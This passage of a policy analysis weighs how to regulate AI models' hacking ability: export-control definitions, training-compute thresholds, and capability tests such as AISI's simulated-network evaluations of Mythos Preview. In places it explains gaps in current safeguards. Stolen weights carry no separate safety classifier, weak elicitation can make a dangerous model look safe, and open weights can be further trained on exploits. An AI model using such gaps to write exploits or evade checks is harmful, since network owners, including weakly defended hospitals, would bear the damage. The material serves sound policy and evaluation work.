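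| A security agent built on a general model | Covered if its makers designed it to write working exploits | Same, with less doubt about intent |

Mythos Preview falls outside the Wassenaar wording if Anthropic's account of its training is true. A government could conclude otherwise by inferring purpose from the model's features, as BIS proposed to do in 2015 for products with zero-day exploits. The first step of the American definition depends on whether the model's properties are "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function, regardless of intent. Anthropic's best argument would be that Mythos Preview writes exploits using coding and reasoning skills that many harmless models share.

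The BIS example of the garage-door opener shows a weakness in that argument. Every opener has some range, but a much longer range counts towards treating it as a detonator. By analogy, a very high level of a common skill could count towards covering a model under the definition. But the controlled transmitter in the example also sends signals specific to blasting caps, and nothing in Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is comparable. Even if the definition covered Mythos Preview, Anthropic could try to use the release for general-purpose software, if its documents from the time of development support that claim.

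GPT-5.4-Cyber is clearly "modified", but the Wassenaar entry also requires that the modification be for generating intrusion software. OpenAI modified the model to refuse fewer security questions and to analyse compiled programs. Neither change was specifically for writing exploits, although some of the requests it no longer refuses may well be for exploits. The entry might therefore not cover even this purpose-built model. Under the US definition, the tuning gave the model special properties that its general version lacks, which weakens any claim that its skills are common ones. OpenAI might still ask for the general-purpose release, because security work is a task rather than a product, and the release depends on whether the developer had a particular type of product in mind.

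Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends the cybersecurity and biology questions Fable 5 blocks to a different model. A test that examines the weights must treat the two alike, and its result for both would change if Anthropic had trained the model on attacks. A test that examines the finished service could separate them, because Anthropic designed the Fable 5 service to prevent hacking. Testing the service makes sense for customers who only send requests over the internet. It is useless for stolen weights, because the safety classifiers are separate systems that aren't part of the weights.

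An open-weight general model escapes both sets of rules because its developer may have had no security purpose and because the rules generally exempt published software. One possible example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which ranked fourth on a general index of model ability in July 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further on exploits. The modified copy would meet the Wassenaar wording, but others could still download the original and do the same.

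A security agent is a product that gives a general model tools and instructions for a set task. OpenAI's Codex Security, for example, works out how somebody might attack a program, tests suspected flaws in isolation and proposes patches for people to review. An agent that only finds and fixes flaws falls outside the entry. The entry does cover an agent designed to write exploits that get past a system's protections, for the same reason it covers older tools for automatic exploit generation, even if only defenders use the agent.

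### Reading intent from training data and tuning

A better design-purpose test might cover the models that this one misses. Brockmann's backgrounder for SIPRI suggests looking for signs of intent at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms reveal very little, because developers use them for everything. Training data can reveal more, because people have to select, label and supplement it, and their choices increasingly reflect the model's intended use. Further choices shape the model itself. Brockmann thinks the approach works well for weapons makers, many of whom prepare their own data or commission a data set for a particular system.

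This works less well for large language models because they acquire most of their general skill by learning from large amounts of unlabelled data, for which Brockmann makes an exception. The later stages of training are more informative. Attack exercises written for reinforcement learning would be good evidence of intent, as would the examples OpenAI used to tune GPT-5.4-Cyber. A regulator with access to such records could identify GPT-5.3-Codex as partly a security model and determine whether Beren's suspicion about Mythos Preview is correct.

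The indicators keep the test focused on design purpose because they concern the developer's choices rather than the model's performance. For that reason, they can't help with Opus 5. If Anthropic's account is accurate, an inspector who read every training record would find that the company deliberately left out cyber exercises. Brockmann accepts that the approach is limited for models designed for many uses, and warns that controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

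Brockmann also suggests adding list entries for particular AI technologies, with technical parameters that make models easier to classify. Such an entry would still test design if its parameter described the training data, but it would test capability if the parameter set a minimum score for writing exploits, however the rest of the entry was worded.

### Adopting an ability as a purpose

The test could also be rescued by considering what developers do after training. A company that measures a model's hacking ability and then offers the model to security teams has arguably made hacking one of the model's purposes, even if the ability came as a surprise. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. It first gave an early version to its own staff on 24 February 2026, found the abilities in testing, and six weeks later offered the model to partners under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.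 Anthropic (2026) went further in October and opened "advanced cyber capabilities" to qualifying security professionals through several of its general models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

Existing laws give some support for judging a product's purpose by how it is sold. German judges accept a maker's sales policy as evidence of purpose, and American copyright law separately prohibits technology that a seller markets for breaking digital locks. But a purpose adopted after a model is trained isn't a design purpose in the usual sense. The American export definition rules out inferring purpose from later sales when documents from the time of development show an innocent aim.

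The bigger problem is that the rule would apply to a company that tests its model, discovers a danger and gives defenders a head start, because that company would have adopted the ability. It would not apply to a company that publishes an equally capable model without testing it. Developers would then have a reason not to measure hacking ability, or at least not to talk about it.

Adoption also gives odd results when a company offers only part of an ability. Anthropic lets ordinary users of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, so that they can write more secure programs, but blocks requests to generate exploits. On this theory, finding flaws is a purpose of Opus 5 but exploiting them is not, even though the weights can do both.

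By this point the test has largely become a capability test. The model's measured capability mostly determines the result, because a company can't sensibly offer security teams an ability that its model lacks. The offer is further evidence of the company's knowledge and plans, which would help in deciding whether somebody deserves punishment, but it adds very little to an assessment of how dangerous the model would be if others got hold of it.

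### Applying the test to products

The last option is to leave general models untested and apply the design-purpose test to the products that companies build on them. A product such as Codex Security has a purpose that its maker can state and a regulator can check against its instructions, tools and advertising. So would an agent built to break into foreign networks. For such products, the test works roughly as it does for other software.

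A product can also be more dangerous than the model inside it. OpenAI has observed that elaborate agent software improves existing models' results by letting them use more computing time. In Cheng and colleagues' ExploitBench results, one model besides Mythos Preview gained full control of the browser engine, on 2 of 41 vulnerabilities, but only with a proprietary agent system. A test of the bare model alone would have underestimated its capability.

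However, Mythos Preview achieved the same on 21 of the 41 with the benchmark's standard set-up, so the model made a much larger difference than the product around it. The set-up that Carlini and colleagues used to find thousands of flaws was also simple: Claude Code (Anthropic's ordinary coding product), a paragraph of instructions and an isolated place to run the program. A rule on security products would apply to companies that sell finished agents, many of them to defenders, but not to an intruder who had the same model and wrote similar instructions.

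## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

If Anthropic's account of Opus 5 is accurate, no test of purpose would cover the model. The United States, the EU and California have all written rules based instead on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Although training compute doesn't measure hacking or any other skill, developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, an inspector can check the figure against records of chips and hours, and nobody has to decide what the developer intended.

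### Counting operations

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models, engineers usually estimate the total as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

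Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. Such a model would be roughly the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta published in 2024. To reach 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need about 42 trillion tokens or a model nearly three times as large.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should count only the active parameters. The formula leaves out the compute used to generate a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning.

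### Entry 4E091 and the 10²⁶ line

The United States briefly had an export control based on this count. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025. It added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Companies would have needed a licence to export these weights to any country, and BIS would normally have refused one except for 18 favoured destinations, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The rule put no new restrictions on hosted access.

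BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It thought controls on models below 10²⁶ would be ineffective because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, at about 10²⁶, to make threatening activities significantly easier, but the threshold had little to do with a measured level of danger.

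Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had reached the threshold, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Developers could also train a published model further, with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or sometimes more, without bringing it under the entry. That is over half the compute used to train the 400-billion-parameter model above, and would be enough to train a model on a great many attack exercises.

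Another exemption amounted to a capability test. The entry did not cover a closed model that was less powerful than the best published model on widely used benchmarks, because a thief would have no reason to steal it. This could exempt a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, but the entry did not cover any model below the threshold, however capable. A model with ordinary general scores and exceptional hacking skill might also have been exempt.

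Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The regulations remained in place until the Department of Commerce formally rescinded them through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts access to compute rather than using it as a stand-in for capability. It requires licences for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

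### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats training compute as evidence of capability. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which depends mainly on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

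A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It bases this decision on evidence such as benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it.

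The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore fall under the European presumption but not the American entry. The Act requires developers to test such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but doesn't require a licence to release it. These duties apply even if the model's weights are public. If the Act included a harmless model by mistake, its developer would have to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas the same mistake under 4E091 could have kept the weights out of most of the world.

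### Frontier models below 10²⁶

BIS set its threshold on the assumption that the next dangerous generation of models would need 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training, so the low totals don't come from omitting reinforcement learning.

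The word "most" allows for exceptions, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that several Opus models, possibly including Opus 5, fell below that line. If Opus 5 did and Mythos 5 did not, a 10²⁶ rule would cover only Mythos 5, despite the two models' similar results on simulated networks. Nesov had earlier put the original training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶, but lowered the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure. Compute is hard to estimate from outside, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

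Anthropic now thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a rule based only on that number could miss strong models. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

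David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would raise costs for smaller developers and help the best-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after those remarks, weakens the comparison, since some frontier models evidently used less than ten times the proposed threshold. But Sacks also worries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that a draft federal bill with this threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies. That seems likely as computing gets cheaper, unless the law also sets a minimum company size.

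### How fast a fixed threshold goes stale

A threshold loses its meaning as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

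Here *k* is how much a model's score rises with more compute, and *b* reflects the quality of its training methods. The team estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within one generation share training methods and differ mainly in scale. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

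At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The requirement falls tenfold about every 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years), so by the spring of 2026 a developer could have matched a model at BIS's threshold with 10²⁵ operations. Lowering the threshold tenfold, as Anthropic proposed, would offset 15 months of progress, which is less than the 22 months between the Diffusion Rule's publication and its formal rescission.

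The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates from the same study.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Compute after two years for an ability that took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* from Llama 2 only | 4 times | 20 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Central estimate | 6 times | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Models with the best training methods | 9 times | 13 months | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
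| *k* from Llama 3.1 only | 20 times | 9 months | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The full range of estimates runs from almost no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 estimate, although they found no good reason to exclude it. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold would be badly outdated within the two or three years that legislation often takes.

The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many help much more in large training runs. In one hypothetical example, a technique saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Small developers may therefore catch up more slowly than the table implies.

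The scores measure general ability. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 far more in writing exploits than in most other tests, so the compute needed for a given level of hacking ability may be falling at quite a different rate, though nobody seems to have measured that rate.

### Distillation and computation during use

Developers can also lower the count by training a small model on the answers of a larger one (distillation). Suppose a company uses a model with a trillion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a 40-billion-parameter model on them. Generating text takes two operations per active parameter for each token, so writing the answers takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the small model takes only 2.4 × 10²⁴.

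Whether the small model crosses a threshold depends on which computation the rule counts. The recitals to the EU's AI Act, which explain how to read it, count the generation of synthetic training data, so the total would exceed 10²⁵. The American entry left out the "collection and curation" of training data, and a company could argue that this exclusion covered the answers. A developer that gets the answers by querying a competitor's hosted model may have no way of knowing how much computation went into them. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the final training run doesn't reflect these other sources of compute. Their sixfold figure therefore probably understates how far the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls once a stronger model exists to learn from.

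A threshold on training compute cannot capture what users gain by adding computation after release. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before it answers. People can also run a model many times. Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs. If each run of the 400-billion-parameter model produced a million tokens, a thousand runs would take 8 × 10²⁰ operations, about one 45,000th of what training took. If a single run had a 1% chance of finding a working attack, and the runs were independent, a thousand runs would almost certainly find one.

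### Compute as a first filter

All this makes compute a poor basis for deciding which models are too dangerous to release. It is better used to choose which models to test, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Testing every new model for hacking ability would be expensive and mostly pointless, since the great majority are far too weak to matter. Regulators can also use a compute count to identify, months in advance, which models to prepare for.

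A mistaken filter also does less harm than a mistaken ban. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests, so the regulator can set the threshold low. Suppose a regulator in January 2025 had wanted to test every model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, and expected to revise the threshold after two years. On the central estimate, it should have divided that number by 36 and started at about 2.8 × 10²⁴. That threshold would include many more developers. Sacks's objection is strong if they all face the full set of duties at once, but much weaker if crossing the threshold requires only a notification and a short screening test.

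Regulators could replace compute with a measure that accounts for better training methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More efficient methods lower this loss even when compute stays the same, so using it would correct one of the main faults of a compute threshold. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. If Beren is right that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview to hack, a limit based on loss alone would have missed that training.

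A compute threshold also needs a way to cover capable models that fall below it. The European Commission can designate such models, and it can change the threshold without new legislation, for example when training becomes more efficient. To designate models well, the Commission needs evidence of their capability from a source other than the compute count, such as outside testers or the developer's own results.

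## Restricting models by measured hacking ability

A capability-based rule restricts a model if it performs too well on hacking tasks. A compute count can identify models worth testing, but only a test shows whether a model can break into a computer. Whoever writes the rule must choose the harmful act of concern, the tasks used to represent it, the tools and amount of effort the model gets, the scoring method, the threshold, and what happens to a model that crosses it. The same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on these choices.

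The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described its tests of Mythos Preview in enough detail for readers to follow most of these decisions. It reports scores and leaves others to set thresholds and restrictions.

### From a harmful act to a score

"Hacking ability" is too vague to test. A more usable criterion would be whether a model can take over a company's network without human help once someone has given it access. Two types of task in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* are proxies for parts of this ability.

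The simpler kind of test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Scoring is easy because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. AISI's challenges have four levels of difficulty, and no model could complete a task at the top level, expert, before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

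Each challenge tests only one skill, though, while an intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16.

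The gap between the two models depends on the scoring method. Mythos Preview completed three takeovers and the other model completed none, but on average they completed 69% and 50% of the steps. A rule restricting models that average at least half the steps would cover both, while a rule restricting models that can complete a takeover would cover only Mythos Preview.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 25% will fail all ten attempts in about 6% of such tests (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). More attempts would narrow the range, but each can take a lot of compute, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

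Other testers count successes differently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs its own simulated networks 16 times and records a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 works is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The same model could therefore be scored at 10% or 81%. The 81% figure is more realistic for an attacker who can keep trying, and the 10% figure for one whom a security team would notice after the first failure. A percentage in a legal threshold means little unless the threshold also specifies the counting method.

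A model's measured hacking ability also depends on how much effort testers put into getting its best performance, which they call "elicitation". Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each easy challenge and 50 million for each hard one. On the simulated network, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. An attacker with more tokens can continue past that limit. Better agent software can also improve results, as it did in ExploitBench.

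A high score on a hacking test is good evidence that a model has that ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early. Regulators can partly correct for this by requiring a minimum testing effort and by restricting models that come close to the threshold as well as those that cross it. This margin also restricts more harmless models.

### What the simulated networks lacked

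AISI's networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody was defending them, and they lacked security features that real networks often have. According to AISI's paper on the networks, which a commenter quotes in the Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, one monitoring product was running, but the testers hadn't configured it to block anything. They counted the alerts but left them out of the overall scores, so a model could set off many alerts without lowering its score. The networks also had fewer machines, services and files than real ones, according to another extract on Hacker News, so the model had fewer irrelevant things to search through.

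AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network. It can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. How much this limitation matters depends on whom the rule is meant to protect. Many small hospitals and local utilities probably have weakly defended networks, so AISI's test is fairly realistic for them, though not for a large bank.

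Because the hacking tests lack defences, they overstate the danger a model poses to a target with a good security team. They also limit the model's budget, which understates the danger it would pose in the hands of a rich attacker. Nobody knows the size of either error, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

A failed test can be just as hard to interpret. AISI has a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. In the first round of tests, Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems. AISI later tested the stronger version that Anthropic had released to its partners in April. Epoch AI reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. A regulator who relied on the first round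 would have underestimated the model that partners were using.

Fewer results are available for later models. CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks built by the company Irregular, provides a useful comparison. Irregular told Epoch AI that the scores from different laboratories are comparable. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. A threshold of 25% would cover the two Mythos models, and one of 15% would add Opus 4.8. The scores don't measure how much damage a model can do at each level, so choosing between the thresholds requires a separate judgement about that.

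Opus 5 is the clearest case of a capability test working better than a test of purpose. An early version did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so a rule based on performance there would treat the two models alike, regardless of what Anthropic left out of Opus 5's training.

AISI thinks its current test networks, which have no defences, will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It plans to build hardened networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

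### Writing exploits and finding flaws

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

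Epoch AI found reasonable explanations for why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks were also saturated, meaning that the best models already scored near the maximum and a stronger one could not score much higher. A rule that uses a saturated benchmark can still separate weak models from strong ones, but not a strong model from one that is far more dangerous.

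The highest possible score isn't always 100%, either. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of 898 known flaws, or 17%. The benchmark's creators estimated for Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of those flaws let an attacker run code of their choice. Using the midpoint of that estimate, about 584 flaws probably do, and counting only those would raise the model's score to 27%. A law with a 20% threshold would cover Mythos Preview only if it used the smaller total.

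Epoch AI found it much harder to measure whether the model was better at finding flaws. It found no unsaturated benchmark for that skill except a private Anthropic test that also involves exploits, so it looked at real-world results. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, just after Anthropic gave partners access. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

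But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free usage credits, and anyone who spends that much more on searching will find more vulnerabilities. The partners who praised the model were receiving some of those credits. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, gave a less favorable report. They had reportedly used several AI scanners already. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools.

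The curl result is suggestive, but it covers only one library, which may have had few flaws left to find. The startup AISLE's claim that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic publicised is also suggestive, but recognising a flaw isn't quite the same as finding it in a large program. Epoch AI seems right to conclude that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, and that its clearest advantages are raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

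A rule covering "models that can find vulnerabilities" would include many models that anyone can already use, and testers would struggle to show which of them is better at it. Testers can measure the ability described by "models that can write working exploits for known flaws", and that ability jumped in April 2026.

### The US order of 2 June 2026

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 uses measured hacking ability to decide which AI models qualify for a federal programme. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May. The order gave three agencies 60 days to devise classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward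 national security* lists the agencies as the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA administers the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

Crossing the threshold has very few consequences for a model. The agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order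 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

The label also widens access for some people. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for federal, state and local government and for the companies and institutions that run critical infrastructure, including small local banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas. It also sets up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The order relies on prosecution against attackers, and tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone used AI to break into a computer.

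Keeping benchmarks classified prevents developers from training their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. It also avoids showing hostile governments what the NSA worries about. But a developer can't predict the result or check it afterwards. This matters little as long as taking part is voluntary. Skadden thinks the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and if a licence ever depended on the result, a company would have no good way to contest it. The agencies could avoid most of this problem by publishing the kinds of task and the threshold and keeping only the individual test items secret.

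The government issued an export directive on two Anthropic models without waiting for the new process, ten days after the order and seven weeks before the framework was due.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China has proposed thresholds that carry a legal restriction. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

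Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the limits in the draft's annex. Exporters would need a licence for the technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a "globally leading level", which the annex defines as the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

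The top-ten condition tests a model's capability relative to other models, which has no particular connection with danger. If fifteen models could take over a company's network, the condition would miss five of them. A model could also drop out of the top ten only because its rivals improved. Since the annex refers to mainstream evaluations, the condition could also overlook a model that is exceptional only at hacking, as the Diffusion Rule's benchmark exemption could have.

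Two other entries deal with hacking directly. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026), China would ban exports of technology for the AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The commerce ministry says it listed the malicious-code technology because it can be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, or to get around national security defences.

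That reasoning is about what the technology can do, whatever its maker intended. The name of the banned item is less clear. It could mean only tools built to produce malware, or any model able to produce it. The ban would not cover a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview on the first reading, but it might cover many strong coding models on the second. The choice of reading makes a large difference because no licence is available for a banned technology.

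The proposal is much less strict about hosted access. Offering a restricted model to foreigners through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting it, but installing it on servers abroad would. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai was freely downloadable when the proposal came out. These exemptions don't fit well with the aim of keeping hacking ability away from criminals, because an open-weight release is the one kind of export that nobody can reverse. They make more sense if Beijing mainly wants to know which technology is leaving the country while its companies keep their foreign customers.

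The comment period ran until 15 November. Token Runner found no final version on the ministry's pages on 28 October, but since the day of publication companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Registration is not a licence. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

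A fixed list also needs maintenance. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promises to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced. This policy is sensible for protecting a lead over foreign competitors but riskier for malicious code, because an outdated attack tool still works on systems that nobody has updated.

### The companies' own thresholds

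AI developers also set their own thresholds, mostly in words rather than scores. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rated a model "high" in cybersecurity if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set its threshold at giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Anthropic tested for hacking ability but stated in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the company's safety policy set no formal threshold for that ability.

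Verbal thresholds describe the harm itself, so they don't go out of date when a benchmark becomes saturated. But it is hard to decide whether a model meets them. For example, tests on AISI's undefended networks can't show whether a model can defeat "reasonably hardened" targets, so a company with only that kind of evidence has to guess. Two companies, both with a commercial interest in the outcome, could draw different conclusions from the same scores, each with some justification.

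Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 after its testers had seen what the model could do, even though it had no formal threshold. This is a point in favour of judgement over fixed numbers, at least where the company is cautious, but outsiders can't count on a company being cautious.

### Absolute ability and marginal capability

Each of these thresholds could be based either on what a model can do (absolute ability) or on what it adds beyond the tools its users could already get (marginal capability).

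Anthropic uses the marginal version for one part of Fable 5's safeguards. In a post on the model's redeployment, Anthropic says it tries to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many of those models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks Fable 5 should be allowed to find and fix it too, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about it. Anthropic doesn't apply this reasoning to exploits, and blocks the model from generating them automatically.

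Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating failures of its safeguards, the same model behavior can receive different ratings depending on what other tools can do. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If somebody had tricked a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, the failure would have been rated a serious incident. The same failure today would be rated zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

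The table applies the two approaches to an imaginary model that can find a new class of flaws. The timing is invented but plausible, given Logan Graham's forecast that rivals would match Mythos Preview within six to eighteen months.

| Months after release | What other models offer | Absolute rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No other model can find these flaws | Restricted | Restricted |
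| 6 | One rival can, but only vetted customers may use it | Restricted | Restricted |
| 12 | Several public models can, but their makers block such requests | Restricted | Unclear |
| 18 | Anyone can download a model that finds them | Restricted | Allowed |

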